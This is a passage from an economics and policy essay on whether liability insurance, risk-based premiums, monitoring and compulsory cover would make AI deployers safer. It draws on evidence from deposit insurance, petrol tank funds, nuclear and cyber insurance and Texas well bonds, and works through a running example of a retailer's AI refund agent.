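*Risk-based premiums* have the same effect as uninsured depositors who can see the gamble, because the owners are left with $2.50 in either case, but the fund has to be able to see the gamble too. Anginer and colleagues note critics' concern that governments may lack the information or the incentive to set such premiums correctly. Trout writes that in the US, the federal flood insurance programme has struggled with pricing, and the programmes that back insurance for terrorism and nuclear accidents charge essentially flat rates.

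*Limits on cover* give uninsured lenders a reason to watch the bank. In the table, holders of the $10 of subordinated debt would lose everything if the gamble failed, so they would demand $20 if it succeeded. Gropp and Vesala think they found this effect in Europe. The effect depends on lenders believing that the government will stick to the limit.

Supervision replaces some of the scrutiny that insured depositors no longer provide. Anginer and colleagues divided countries by their supervisors' legal powers, such as the power to replace a bank's managers. In countries with stronger powers, fully insuring deposits had no significant effect on a bank's contribution to system-wide risk in calm years and reduced it during the crisis. In countries with weaker powers, it increased that contribution in both periods. Only about 2% of the observations came from countries with full cover, so the result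 comes from few banks. The comparison is also based on the powers supervisors had, which they may not have used.

Voluntary membership may also have weakened the effects of deposit insurance in Kansas. At least 35% of the state banks there stayed out of the scheme, and Calomiris and Jaremski found weaker effects than in Nebraska and South Dakota, where membership was compulsory. But the banks that stayed out were better capitalised, which left the scheme with the riskier ones.

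An AI deployer faces only some of these restraints:

- Retentions and policy limits usually leave part of the loss with the deployer, provided it has enough assets to pay.
- An insurer may charge a risk-based premium, but nobody charges for an expected rescue.
- No general rule makes deployers hold capital against their agents' mistakes.
- Most deployers have no equivalent of a bank supervisor, since consumer regulators usually act only after an agent has broken the law.
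- A profitable firm has a valuable business to lose, like the bank in the last row of the table. Gropp and Vesala found that European banks whose market value exceeded the book value of their assets did not reduce their risk when explicit insurance arrived, which fits the idea that they were already careful.

### How a deployer's cover differs from a deposit guarantee

Deposit insurance protects a bank's creditors, and much of its harm comes from creditors no longer checking the bank. Liability insurance pays what a deployer owes the people it harms. The independent sellers on the retailer's site already could not inspect its refund agent, so insuring the retailer does little to reduce their scrutiny. The closest parallel to a creditor who stops checking the bank is a business customer that accepts proof of insurance when it would otherwise have asked for test results.

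In another respect, the bank evidence may understate the danger. When an insured bank fails, its owners still lose their capital, because the insurance protects only depositors. A retailer insured against nearly all its losses would stay in business after its agent harmed the sellers, and its owners would keep their stake.

Most deployers also don't face anything like a bank run. Customers who stop trusting a shop can buy elsewhere, but that doesn't force the shop to sell its assets in a hurry. Insurance may still help a deployer survive a large claim, but the stabilising effect that Anginer and colleagues found during the crisis is not a reason to expect the same benefit from AI insurance.

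A state can underprice a guarantee for years because taxpayers back it, whereas a private insurer has to absorb its own losses. The early US schemes had no state guarantee, and stronger banks left them by switching to national charters as losses mounted. Persistent underpricing is therefore a greater concern when protection comes from an expected government rescue than when it comes from a private insurer.

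### Would a government rescue an AI firm?

Trout argues that governments cannot credibly promise to let a vital industry collapse or to leave the victims of a major disaster without help. Trout applies this argument to the developers of the most advanced AI models, not to the firms that deploy them. A developer would benefit only if a disaster were serious enough to trigger an emergency response and the government saw the industry as too important to lose. Trout thinks the first condition is met until experts can rule out AI agents causing mass casualties or the failure of critical infrastructure. The second seems increasingly likely to hold, because US administrations of both parties have come to treat AI as critical to the economy and national security.

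A government might help a firm without bailing it out, by containing the damage, compensating victims, or offering cheap loans and favourable contracts. The firm would then escape costs that it had caused. Trout looked briefly at the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill and found that such help seemed quite limited, although the companies did rely on the government's emergency response. Some firms in important industries may therefore be unable to count on public money.

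A government rescue of a developer would not pay a retailer's debts to its sellers, though it might keep the model running and allow the developer to honour its indemnities. Among deployers, large banks have the strongest reason to expect help themselves. The closest evidence for how such a deployer might act is the large European banks that did not change their behaviour when governments introduced explicit deposit insurance.

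Trout also suggests that an explicit, limited backstop can be better than an unspoken one. The US programmes for terrorism and nuclear accidents led private firms to take on more financial responsibility, because they knew in advance what the government would cover. Gropp and Vesala make a similar argument about European banks. But there is evidence that the terrorism programme also created moral hazard among insurers.

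The public might instead respond to an AI disaster by demanding tougher regulation. Trout points out that the more likely a firm thinks this is, the less it can count on a rescue. Fear of a backlash would give the industry as a whole a reason to be careful, but it would give each firm a weaker one, because new rules would also fall on competitors that had done nothing wrong. A similar problem arose in nuclear power. From 1975, US operators had to help pay for one another's largest accidents, but only after an accident happened. According to Trout, they did not create an effective body to regulate themselves until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

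## How insurers restrain risk-taking, and how often it works

The operator of Three Mile Island had liability insurance when the accident happened, so its insurer had a financial reason to prevent it. Legal scholars disagree about how often this incentive makes policyholders safer. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers often do a regulator's work, because they have to estimate how likely harm is and decide which precautions are worth having. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), pointed to insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, or that helped clients escape liability without making anybody safer. Trout draws on both works.

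### What each tool can change

An insurer has reason to prevent accidents, even though nobody would buy cover without them. Once it has sold a policy at a fixed price, every claim it prevents before the renewal date adds to its profit. Lower risk also lets it charge less than its rivals.

A retention affects every decision that bears on a loss, including those nobody outside the firm can see, because the firm pays its share whatever caused the loss. Abraham and Schwarcz object that a retention is the part of the risk the insurer doesn't cover, so it is odd to count it as one of the insurer's tools. Trout replies that even a small retention can matter, because people don't respond to cover in proportion to its size. Still, a retention can only limit how much less careful cover makes a firm. To make the retailer safer than it would be uninsured, the insurer needs another tool.

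Risk-based premiums affect precautions that the insurer can measure. An insurer that charges less for safer equipment rewards care every year, whether or not anything would have gone wrong. Raising premiums after a claim, however, depends on harm coming to light quickly. Workers who breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s sued decades later, too late for a higher premium to change what their employers had done. If an AI refund agent pays out too much, the overpayments will probably show up in the accounts within weeks, but if it wrongly refuses a particular group of customers, the error might go unnoticed for years.

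Inspection and monitoring affect habits that can lapse between renewals, such as retesting an agent whenever its vendor changes the underlying model. They also give the insurer the information it needs to set premiums and enforce conditions. Inspection costs money, and Trout notes that courts can hold insurers liable for safety services they undertake, which discourages some from offering them.

Insurers can require specific precautions as a condition of cover. Many cyber insurers won't cover a company unless its staff use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. The insurer needs to know that the precaution is worth having and that the firm has it, but not how much money it saves. Trout suggests that an AI insurer could require defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads.

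Insurers can stop a firm from doing something by refusing to cover it, but only if a law, lender or customer requires cover. Otherwise, the firm can go ahead uninsured. Refusing to pay a careless firm's claim can deter carelessness, as Shavell argued, but may leave the victims with nothing. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* favours milder penalties, such as a higher retention, so that a firm doesn't lose all its cover over a technical slip.

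Insurers can also create new safety measures. American car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal road safety agency did, and later lobbied for compulsory airbags. But one insurer's research also helps its competitors. Abraham and Schwarcz point out that once an insurer has paid to make a client safer, a rival can offer that client a lower premium. Trout cites research on Swiss housing insurance as evidence that monopoly insurers spend more on preventing losses.

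### Drivers who let their insurer watch

The best measurement of monitoring comes from car insurance. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied a large American insurer that invited new customers to plug a device into their cars for up to six months. The device tracked mileage, night driving, speed and harsh braking, and drivers got reminders when they did something that counted against them. Customers who agreed got an immediate discount averaging 4.6%, and their driving score then raised or lowered their premiums at later renewals. The data cover more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016.

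Monitored drivers made fewer claims than the others, but safe drivers have more to gain from being monitored, so they may be more likely to choose it. To isolate the effect of monitoring on driving, Jin and Vasserman compared the same drivers' claims during monitoring and after the device was removed, adjusting for changes among unmonitored drivers over the same period. Drivers made 23% fewer claims while the device was in place. The average driver had it for only 142 days. Scaled up to a full six months, the reduction is about 30%, the figure given in the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021). The researchers counted only liability claims, which arise when a driver is at least partly to blame for an accident involving someone else, because drivers can more easily hide accidents that involve only their own car.

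In the first six months, monitored drivers made about 14 fewer claims per 1,000 drivers than comparable unmonitored drivers. About nine of those 14 came from people driving more carefully while monitored, and the other five came from safer drivers having volunteered. Simply comparing the two groups would therefore have overstated the effect of monitoring by more than half.

The improvement ended when the monitoring did. Drivers had less reason to be careful once the device was no longer scoring them. If firms behave the same way, auditing a refund agent before the policy begins would be a poor substitute for continuing access to the agent's logs.

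Only about 10% to 20% of new customers completed the programme, and Jin and Vasserman expect monitoring to do less for drivers who didn't want it, because they may find it harder to change how they drive. They estimate the average customer would pay $93 to avoid being watched. A company deploying AI agents might object more strongly, since its logs contain customers' personal information and possibly evidence for a lawsuit. The insurer's incentive to monitor can also weaken. In Jin and Vasserman's simulations, it monitors fewer people when it must share the driving data with competitors, for the reason that Abraham and Schwarcz give.

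### Fuel tanks under petrol stations

Insurance for leaking fuel tanks is a closer parallel to insurance for AI deployers, because the policyholders are firms and the leaks harm other people. Most underground tanks installed before 1990 were bare steel, which rusts, and leaking petrol can contaminate drinking water. In 1988, federal rules began to require tank owners to show that they could pay for a leak, either by buying at least $1 million of private cover or by joining a state fund.

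*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compares Michigan, Illinois and Indiana, which all set up funds to insure owners of fuel tanks in 1988 or 1989. Owners in such schemes typically paid about $100 a year for each tank, whether it was new or rusting, and a tax on petrol covered most of the cost. By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its petrol tax and kept its fund open. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 all its tank owners needed private insurance.

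Private insurers charged according to risk. One large insurer's prices ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A double-walled tank cost up to $3,000 more to buy but saved over $5,300 in premiums across 30 years, in present value. In 1997, one insurer refused to cover a typical bare steel system from 1975, and two others quoted $3,800 and $5,610 a year. New systems cost between $825 and $1,350 a year to insure.

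| State | Leaks per 100 facilities per year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 facilities per year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (state fund throughout) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (state fund throughout) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules required owners to protect or replace old tanks by the end of 1998. But they fell by 1.53 more per 100 facilities in Michigan than in Illinois. Yin and colleagues calculate that this difference amounts to more than 3,000 avoided leaks over eight years, which would have cost about $400 million to clean up.

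Michigan started with the most leaks and the oldest tanks, so its leak rate had more room to fall. But if the rate had dropped by the same proportion as in Illinois, it would have ended at about 3.5. It ended at 2.56, about a quarter lower. Selection can't explain the difference either, because the state funds were so cheap that practically every owner joined when one was available, and owners bought private cover only when the state left them no choice.

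Yin and colleagues also found that about the same share of facilities closed in all three states, so Michigan had not simply lost more petrol stations. The likely explanation is that Michigan's owners replaced or shut down the tanks most likely to leak and looked after the others better. Privately insured owners might have hidden leaks to avoid a higher premium, but state inspectors visited 30% to 40% of Michigan's facilities each year, the fine for not reporting a suspected leak was $11,000 a day, and buyers usually tested the soil before buying a site.

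This is strong evidence that firms respond to risk-based premiums, and it fits the theory that a flat premium encourages carelessness. It is weaker evidence that insurance reduces risk on net, because it compares two kinds of cover and includes no uninsured group of stations. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) argues that insurance can do better than fines or safety mandates, because small firms can escape a fine by going bankrupt and firms ignore mandates to manage their risks.

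The state funds could in theory have refused to pay for leaks from tanks that broke the technical rules. William Foskett, an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency, told Yin, Kunreuther and White that states did not necessarily use this power. Owners and legislators saw the money as an entitlement, and somebody had to clean up the pollution anyway. An AI insurer might face similar pressure if refusing a careless retailer's claim would leave hundreds of sellers uncompensated.

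Michigan later reversed its reform. In a conference presentation, Reisner (2018), who ran the state's tank authority, described a cleanup fund that received about $20 million a year from a fee of one cent per gallon of fuel. The fee doesn't depend on how well owners maintain their tanks.

### Factories and nuclear plants

In the 1910s, American workers' compensation laws made employers responsible for injuries at work. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, calls the laws remarkably successful, writing that insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers into workplaces and that injury rates fell by 50% between 1926 and 1945. Insurers plausibly contributed to the fall, but the figure can't establish how much. It doesn't compare insured employers with others, it starts more than a decade after the first laws, and machinery and work changed a great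 deal in those 20 years.

The work of nuclear insurers is better documented. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required American reactor operators to carry insurance and made clear who would be liable for an accident. Insurers formed a pool, American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on some of the compulsory cover and employs nuclear engineers to inspect each plant. If they find problems, the pool adds surcharges to the premium. Trout reports that the surcharges correlate with the federal regulator's findings and with the industry's own safety index, so the pool seems able to tell better plants from worse ones.

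The pool also seems to have judged the overall danger well. A 1981 study estimated from the pool's premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of running a reactor, while a government report had estimated once in 20,000 years. According to Trout, the later accident record was much closer to the insurers' number. The match may be partly luck, since insurers usually charge extra for uncertainty, which would make an accident look more likely than they believed.

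American Nuclear Insurers, an insurance pool, covered the operator of Three Mile Island, but neither good judgement nor a large stake prevented the accident there. Nobody knows how many accidents there would have been without the pool, but its record up to 1979 is not a clear success.

After the Three Mile Island accident, the operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, and founded a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. An operator must belong to the institute to buy cover from the mutual, and the institute's inspections help determine premiums. Serious safety incidents later fell by more than a factor of ten. Trout credits insurers with much of this fall and thinks the mutual is better suited than the pool to improving safety. But the accident also led to tougher regulation and a public backlash, and the evidence doesn't separate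 their effects from those of insurance. The institute once forced out a plant owner's chief executive by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator, which suggests that peer pressure worked partly because the regulator could revoke a licence.

### Cyber insurance

Insurers have sold cover against hacking and data breaches for more than two decades. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that insurers have done little to make their customers more secure.

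Companies had to report thefts of personal information but not most other cyberattacks, which they kept quiet to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Insurers therefore knew little about how often attacks happened or what they cost, and at first mostly covered only data breaches. Even when insurers had past claims, these were a poor guide to future losses because attackers changed their methods. In 2019 and 2020, claims for ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, rose so sharply that insurers doubled or tripled many premiums.

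Insurers also struggled to judge how careful a customer was. Most relied on long questionnaires, which could show that a company used encryption but not whether it had set it up properly. Brokers and clients disliked more intrusive checks, and an insurer that insisted on them risked losing business to one that didn't. So most premiums depended on the customer's revenue or industry, and a company that spent more on security often paid the same premium as before, as the retailer did under a flat premium.

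Many insurers required safeguards such as encryption and multi-factor authentication, although they had little evidence about which ones worked best. They could have learned from their own claims, but the lawyers they supplied to manage a client's response to an attack sometimes didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, in case the victims used the record in court. Trout agrees, and adds that some lawyers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that had been attacked, so its engineers might never learn how the attacker got in.

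Other insurers have also protected clients from lawsuits instead of preventing the harm behind them. Trout cites the sociologist Shauhin Talesh, who found that insurers covering employers against discrimination claims mostly coached them to avoid being sued and did much less to promote fair workplaces. An insurer covering a retailer's refund agent might likewise advise the retailer to route all incident reports through its lawyers and rewrite its terms, without asking why the agent keeps refusing valid refunds.

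Cyber insurance has still been profitable. Insurers paid out about 32% of their premiums in claims in 2017, even though the NotPetya attack that year caused roughly $3 billion of insured losses. Trout takes this as evidence that insurers priced the risk well overall, and blames the bad years of 2020 and 2021 on the pandemic. That explanation doesn't fully fit Schwarcz and Wolff's account, in which the ransomware surge began in 2019. Profits are also poor evidence that customers became safer, because an insurer can make money from careless customers by charging them enough, limiting what it covers and excluding the worst disasters.

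### Would insurers make AI safer?

Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to have at least as much difficulty reducing the risks of most AI systems. Their examples include customer service chatbots that quote the wrong price and agents that order unwanted supplies or transfer money incorrectly, so their argument covers deployers as well as developers. Few laws require firms to report such incidents, experts don't agree on which safeguards work, and most insurers lack the technical staff to audit the systems. Schwarcz and Wolff predict that insurers will help AI companies limit their liability without reducing the risk. They make an exception for self-driving cars, because crashes are frequent and hard to hide.

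Trout's 2026 article replied to them. Trout works for a company that competes to provide AI insurance, though the research predates the job and the company did not fund it. Schwarcz is not a neutral judge of the sceptical case either, having co-written *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*.

Trout first argues that cyber insurers have improved. Some now scan their customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, with help from cloud companies that already hold much of the information, and the industry has agreed on certain basic controls. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, similarly credits insurers' nervousness in the 2010s with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. This reasonably answers the claim that insurers can't see what their customers do, but is weaker evidence that they make customers safer, because neither Trout nor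 Riedenstein compares attacks on insured and uninsured companies. The improvements also took about 20 years, and deployers are already using agents. An AI insurer could copy the idea of continuous scanning immediately, but it would have to work out which controls should be compulsory.

Trout also argues that AI is easier to test than a nuclear reactor, because people can cheaply attack a live system to see how it fails, a practice called *red-teaming*. This argument is strong for a narrow task such as refunds. If testers put 30,000 realistic requests to an agent and it makes no wrong payment, they can be about 95% confident that it makes one in fewer than 1 in 10,000 similar requests. Nobody can test a reactor for meltdowns this way. But the result applies only to the version they tested and to requests like theirs. Testers may learn little about new kinds of attack, or about a rare fault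 that drains every seller's balance at once. The tests would therefore help an insurer more with the retailer's frequent small losses than with its worst loss.

The third reply is that crude premiums are still useful. Trout says an insurer that can't tell careful firms from careless ones can still charge more for larger deployments, which discourages firms from using AI too widely. Shavell made the same argument about miles driven, but it works only if the premium rises with activity. A premium based on revenue may not, because a retailer can hand its agent far more refunds without earning any more. The memo on mandatory insurance expects AI insurers to start with measures such as revenue and industry, because customers want quick quotes and the companies that insure the insurers want comparable figures. Even if insurers count what agents handle, an insurer that ignores precautions when setting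 premiums gives up a key way to reward care, as Trout concedes. The argument matters most for firms that bear too little of the harm they cause even without insurance, which Trout believes is true of the leading AI developers.

Both sides see value in disclosure. Trout thinks that laws requiring companies to report data breaches pushed cyber insurers towards preventing harm, because the laws made breaches harder to hide. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments collect reports of AI incidents than rely on liability and insurers, and they praise California's 2025 transparency law for large AI developers. That law would not require an ordinary retailer to report that its refund agent had gone wrong.

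### What separates the successes from the failures

Insurers have restrained risk-taking best when they could see how much care a customer took. A tank's age and material are on record, and a device in a car measures braking. A questionnaire about encryption is much less informative. An AI agent that handles refunds falls in between, because a clerk's approval leaves a clear record but the quality of the agent's testing doesn't.

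Insurers also need to know which safeguards work. Engineers already knew that coated or fibreglass tanks resist rust, so insurers only had to reward owners for installing them. Capping the payments an AI agent can make clearly limits the damage, but the value of a particular testing method is harder to establish.

Insurers gain more from safety than from lawyers when liability is clear. A Michigan station owner had to clean up a leak however careful they had been, so the cheapest option was to prevent it. When liability depends on whether a firm took reasonable care, as it did in the Air Canada case, an insurer can also save money by helping its client look careful. Trout adds that courts often judge reasonable care by what the rest of the industry does, so an insurer that covers most of an industry might prefer the industry's standards to stay low. Trout therefore favours strict liability,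 under which a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

The insurer's stake has to be large enough to justify the cost of checking. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. Similarly, in the pollution research Trout reviews, cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes increased harm or reduced it only slightly, but cover for rare disasters such as oil spills appeared to reduce it. Mutuals have an additional reason to prevent losses, because their policyholders own them and keep the savings. Even Abraham and Schwarcz accept that insurers specialising in one industry can be effective.

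The monitored drivers are an exception to the rule about size. They paid only about $380 for six months of liability cover, yet the insurer still found it worthwhile to watch them because the device was cheap and worked automatically. Insurers send engineers to visit nuclear plants but are unlikely to send one to a retailer with a $10 million policy. The retailer's insurer might still read the agent's logs every day if the retailer agrees to share them and the premium depends on what they contain.

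## When the firm was already shielded from the harm it causes

Insurers can do the most good with judgment-proof customers, those that could not have paid for the harm themselves, because these firms have little reason to test their agents before they buy insurance. The retailer in the earlier examples could pay its sellers the full $10 million, so it had good reason to test its agent even without insurance.

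### A start-up with $2 million

Suppose a start-up runs the same refund agent on a similar site, but has only $2 million in assets. As before, a fault would cost independent sellers $10 million, and a $200,000 testing programme cuts the yearly chance of one from 8% to 3%. The start-up can't lose more than $2 million, so testing saves it only 5% of that, or $100,000 a year. It skips the tests even though it has no insurance. Its expected loss from faults is then $160,000 a year, while the expected harm to sellers is $800,000.

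Now suppose the law makes the start-up buy cover for the whole $10 million. The insurer can check whether the start-up tests the agent, and it charges $300,000 a year if the start-up does and $800,000 if it doesn't. Testing now saves the start-up $500,000 a year in premiums, so it tests, and the agent is safer than it was without insurance.

An insurer that can't check whether the start-up tests its agents will assume it doesn't and charge a flat $800,000 a year. A flat premium gives the start-up no reason to be more careful, so each agent it runs is as dangerous as before. But the yearly cost of running an agent rises from $160,000 to $800,000, so the start-up gives up any agent worth less than that.

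This works only if the flat premium covers the full expected loss. If a regulator capped it at $100,000, an untested agent would cost the start-up less than it did without insurance.

Flat-premium cover can also make a judgment-proof firm more careless. If an equally good testing programme cost only $80,000, the uninsured start-up would buy it, because testing would save it $100,000. With full cover at a flat premium, testing would save the start-up nothing, so it would not buy the programme.

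Shavell set out most of this logic in *The judgment proof problem* (1986). Shavell (2005) applied the argument to compulsory insurance and added that requiring insurance may exclude people with few assets from the activity.

A government could instead require a minimum level of assets. If only firms with $10 million could run refund agents, the start-up would have to raise more money and would then have as much reason to test as the large retailer. Trout reports that, in theory, asset requirements may work better than insurance when firms mostly control how likely harm is, and insurance may work better when they mostly control how large it is. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, studied precautions that limit the size of the harm and found that completely banning judgment-proof people from the activity could be the best policy.

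The economist T. Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990 that bankruptcy can also subsidise precautions. If the start-up spends $200,000 on testing and the agent fails anyway, the sellers get $1.8 million instead of $2 million, so they have in effect paid for the tests. With a 3% chance of failure, the subsidy is worth only $6,000 a year to the start-up. A firm that expected to fail half the time would get back half of its spending on precautions. Trout, summarising Beard, adds that the subsidy applies only to precautions that make harm less likely and does little to prevent rare disasters.

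Owners may also have more to lose than the firm's current assets, because bankruptcy costs them its future profits. In the example, the start-up would test without insurance if its owners had more than $4 million at stake, such as $2 million in assets and slightly more in future profits. Trout describes a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which the prospect of losing future profits can make firms very careful. But the model also predicts that a firm will take less care if poor sales are more likely than a lawsuit to bankrupt it, because spending money on tests makes it more likely to fail from poor sales. Many start-ups are probably in that position.

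### Texas oil and gas wells

An oil or gas well can harm the environment if its operator doesn't plug it properly after production ends. A small operator may go bankrupt instead and leave the state with an *orphan well*. In 2001, Texas passed a law requiring every operator to post a bond, a financial guarantee that pays for damage the operator can't cover. The state had introduced a partial requirement in 1991. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), the companies that sold these bonds based their premiums on an operator's safety record and ability to pay for environmental damage.

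*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) compares Texas operators that already had to carry a bond with similar ones that, in the same month, didn't yet have to. This was possible because operators had to comply with the rule when they renewed their annual licences, between March 2002 and February 2003, and the state regulator had assigned each one its renewal month.

Most of the operators were tiny. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* shows that two fifths of them had revenues below about $86,000 a year, in 2010 dollars, while the largest took in more than $2 billion. The rule hit the small ones hardest:

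- Among the smallest fifth of operators, 28% left the industry in the year the rule took effect, compared with 17% the year before. The rate for the largest fifth stayed at 7%.
- The smallest 80% cut their output by about 5% when they became subject to the rule. Licence renewals had no measurable effect on output in the three years before or after.
- Smaller operators handed over many of their sites. Among the smallest three fifths, 15.6% of leases changed hands that year, compared with 9% in neighbouring years. For their most productive leases, the share rose from 3.9% to 12.8%.

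Most of the lost production therefore moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production ended, and Boomhower suggests that its environmental harm may have exceeded its value.

Environmental harm fell sharply after the rule. Operators leaving the industry abandoned about 16 wells a month before it and about three a month afterwards. Violations of water protection rules fell by about a quarter, mostly among small operators. Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well) per active drilling rig fell by about 69%.

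The evidence that small operators left or shrank is stronger than the evidence on pollution, because the pollution results mostly compare Texas before and after the law. Boomhower checked them against neighbouring Louisiana, which didn't change its rules. In this comparison, the share of departing firms that left orphan wells fell by almost the same amount, and the estimated fall in blowouts shrank to 51%. Other Texas regulations introduced in 2001 and 2002 were mostly procedural and unlikely to explain the improvement.

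Unlike the study of Michigan's petrol stations, which compared two kinds of cover, the Texas evidence shows what happened when firms went from little or no guarantee to a compulsory one. Harm fell, partly because the worst operators left and partly because practices improved, though the figures don't cleanly separate the two effects. A bond also differs somewhat from liability insurance because its issuer can usually try to recover what it pays from the operator. It therefore creates less moral hazard than a policy that pays claims without seeking the money back from the customer.

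### Which distortions affect an ordinary deployer

Being unable to pay is only one reason firms take too little care. Trout calls such reasons distortions, and argues that they determine how much insurance could reduce harm. The large retailer tests its agent even without insurance, so a good insurer can at best keep it testing. The start-up doesn't, so a good insurer can cut the chance of a fault from 8% to 3%. Whether an insurer achieves this depends on the kind of customer, risk and insurer, and on how much insurers compete.

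Trout applied this framework to the developers of the most advanced AI models and concluded, with some surprise, that inability to pay was not their main distortion. Based on 2025 figures, Alphabet or Microsoft could easily pay a $20 billion claim, about the most that commercial insurers could cover, although some start-ups probably couldn't. Trout thought insurers could do more to correct four other distortions. Some of these apply more than others to a company that buys and deploys an agent.

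Developers are competing for a market they expect to be enormous. Fixing errors that customers notice, such as invented answers, helps them compete, but preventing rare disasters doesn't. As evidence of neglect, Trout cites reports of developers rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities, and a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research given higher priority. A retailer may also feel it can't wait once rivals have replaced their clerks. Since unhappy shoppers can go elsewhere, the independent sellers face most of the danger. Financial pressure makes this worse. Trout cites studies that found less safe products or more workplace injuries at firms with low operating margins.

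*Research that rivals can copy.* Safety research costs a lot up front and competitors can use the results, so each developer has reason to do too little. Ordinary deployers don't do this research, but they need tests, which raise a similar problem. A good collection of tricks that fool refund agents would help every retailer, but no single retailer would want to pay for all of it. An insurer with hundreds of retail customers might. The vendor might too, since it sells the same agent to many retailers and profits from improving it, so insurers probably have less to add for deployers than for developers.

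After the accident at Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and damaging details about both companies began to emerge. Other nuclear operators pressed for a settlement because the publicity was hurting the whole industry. Trout thinks that a major AI accident could similarly damage every developer's reputation, and that each has an incentive to rely on the others' caution. Retailers have much less at stake, because they could go back to using clerks if the public turned against refund agents. Thousands of retailers are therefore unlikely to police one another as the nuclear operators eventually did.

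*Overconfidence.* Trout argues that founders of young technology firms tend to be optimistic, and that the firm willing to build powerful agents fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. The same applies to deployers. If a hundred retailers each estimate how often their agent will fail, the one with the lowest estimate will probably be the first to replace its clerks. It will soon discover its mistake if errors are frequent, but the agent might run for years before a rare fault drains every seller's balance.

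Managers' short tenures have a similar effect in any industry. A head of customer service who leaves after three years has about a 78% chance of never seeing a fault with an 8% chance of occurring each year. But if the insurance premium rises by $500,000 when testing stops, the cost appears in this year's budget.

Ordinary deployers therefore share some of the developers' overconfidence but less of the other three distortions. For small deployers, being unable to pay for the harm they cause may matter more than all four.

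### Who would make the firm buy cover

A firm that can't pay for the harm it causes usually has no financial reason to buy full cover. Full cover and testing would cost the start-up $500,000 a year, while having neither costs it $160,000. Four fifths of the premium would pay for losses it would never have borne. *The judgment proof problem* gives a similar example in which a person buys $100,000 of cover and seven tenths of the premium goes towards liability they would otherwise escape. Even someone who dislikes risk may sensibly refuse such cover. So the firms that insurance could improve most are among the least likely to buy it.

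Someone else has to require the start-up to carry insurance. Large business customers often can, and Trout reports that AI developers practically need general liability and cyber policies to sell to them. Larger sellers on the start-up's site could make a similar demand, but small ones may depend on the site too heavily to do so. People who have no contract with the start-up can't demand anything, so only a law can protect them in this way.

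Trout doubts that requiring ordinary deployers to buy insurance would achieve much, because insurers selling many firms modest cover against all sorts of harm would have little reason to spend much effort on each one and would mostly wait for claims. Trout would instead require a few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. But the Texas operators and the Michigan petrol stations were mostly small businesses with modest policies, and they became safer when they had to buy cover priced on risk. Insurers could, however, check their precautions more easily than they can check how an agent was tested.

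The amount of cover also matters. The table shows what happens to the start-up when the insurer can see whether it tests, assuming the policy pays first and the start-up's assets pay next.

| Rule | Yearly value of testing to the start-up | Does it test? | Yearly cost of running the agent | Sellers receive after a $10m loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compulsory cover | $100,000 | No | $160,000 | $2m |
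| $1m of compulsory cover | $150,000 | No | $240,000 | $3m |
| $3m of compulsory cover | $250,000 | Yes | $350,000 | $5m |
| $10m of compulsory cover | $500,000 | Yes | $500,000 | $10m |
| $10m of compulsory cover, but liability capped at $2m | $100,000 | No | $160,000 | $2m |

A $3 million policy is enough to make the start-up test, but it leaves the sellers with half of the loss. It also makes the agent look cheaper than it is, since the true cost with testing is $500,000. A payment ceiling that cut a $10 million loss to $5 million would not benefit the insurer or the start-up, because together they would pay $5 million either way.

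The bonds that oil companies must post are often far too small to pay for cleaning up their wells. *Managing Environmental Liability* finds that required bonds wouldn't cover the average cost of plugging an orphan well in 11 of 13 states. According to ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death*, Texas holds $565 million in bonds, but plugging and cleaning up its wells could cost $37.9 billion. Requiring bonds still seems to have improved behaviour in Texas, perhaps because many small operators previously had almost nothing at stake.

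Firms can also move a risk to a company that can't pay for the harm. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) followed hundreds of thousands of well transfers between 1992 and 2023. Low-revenue wells were especially likely to go to low-revenue firms, and transferred wells were less likely to be plugged. Some transfers may simply have cut costs, but transferring a well was also a way to avoid liability. A retailer might do something similar by putting its agent in a subsidiary with few assets. *Strategic judgment proofing* (2006) analyses another tactic, in which an entrepreneur pledges assets to a lender who gets paid before accident victims. A rule that applied to everyone who ran an agent, regardless of their size or structure, would be harder to avoid.

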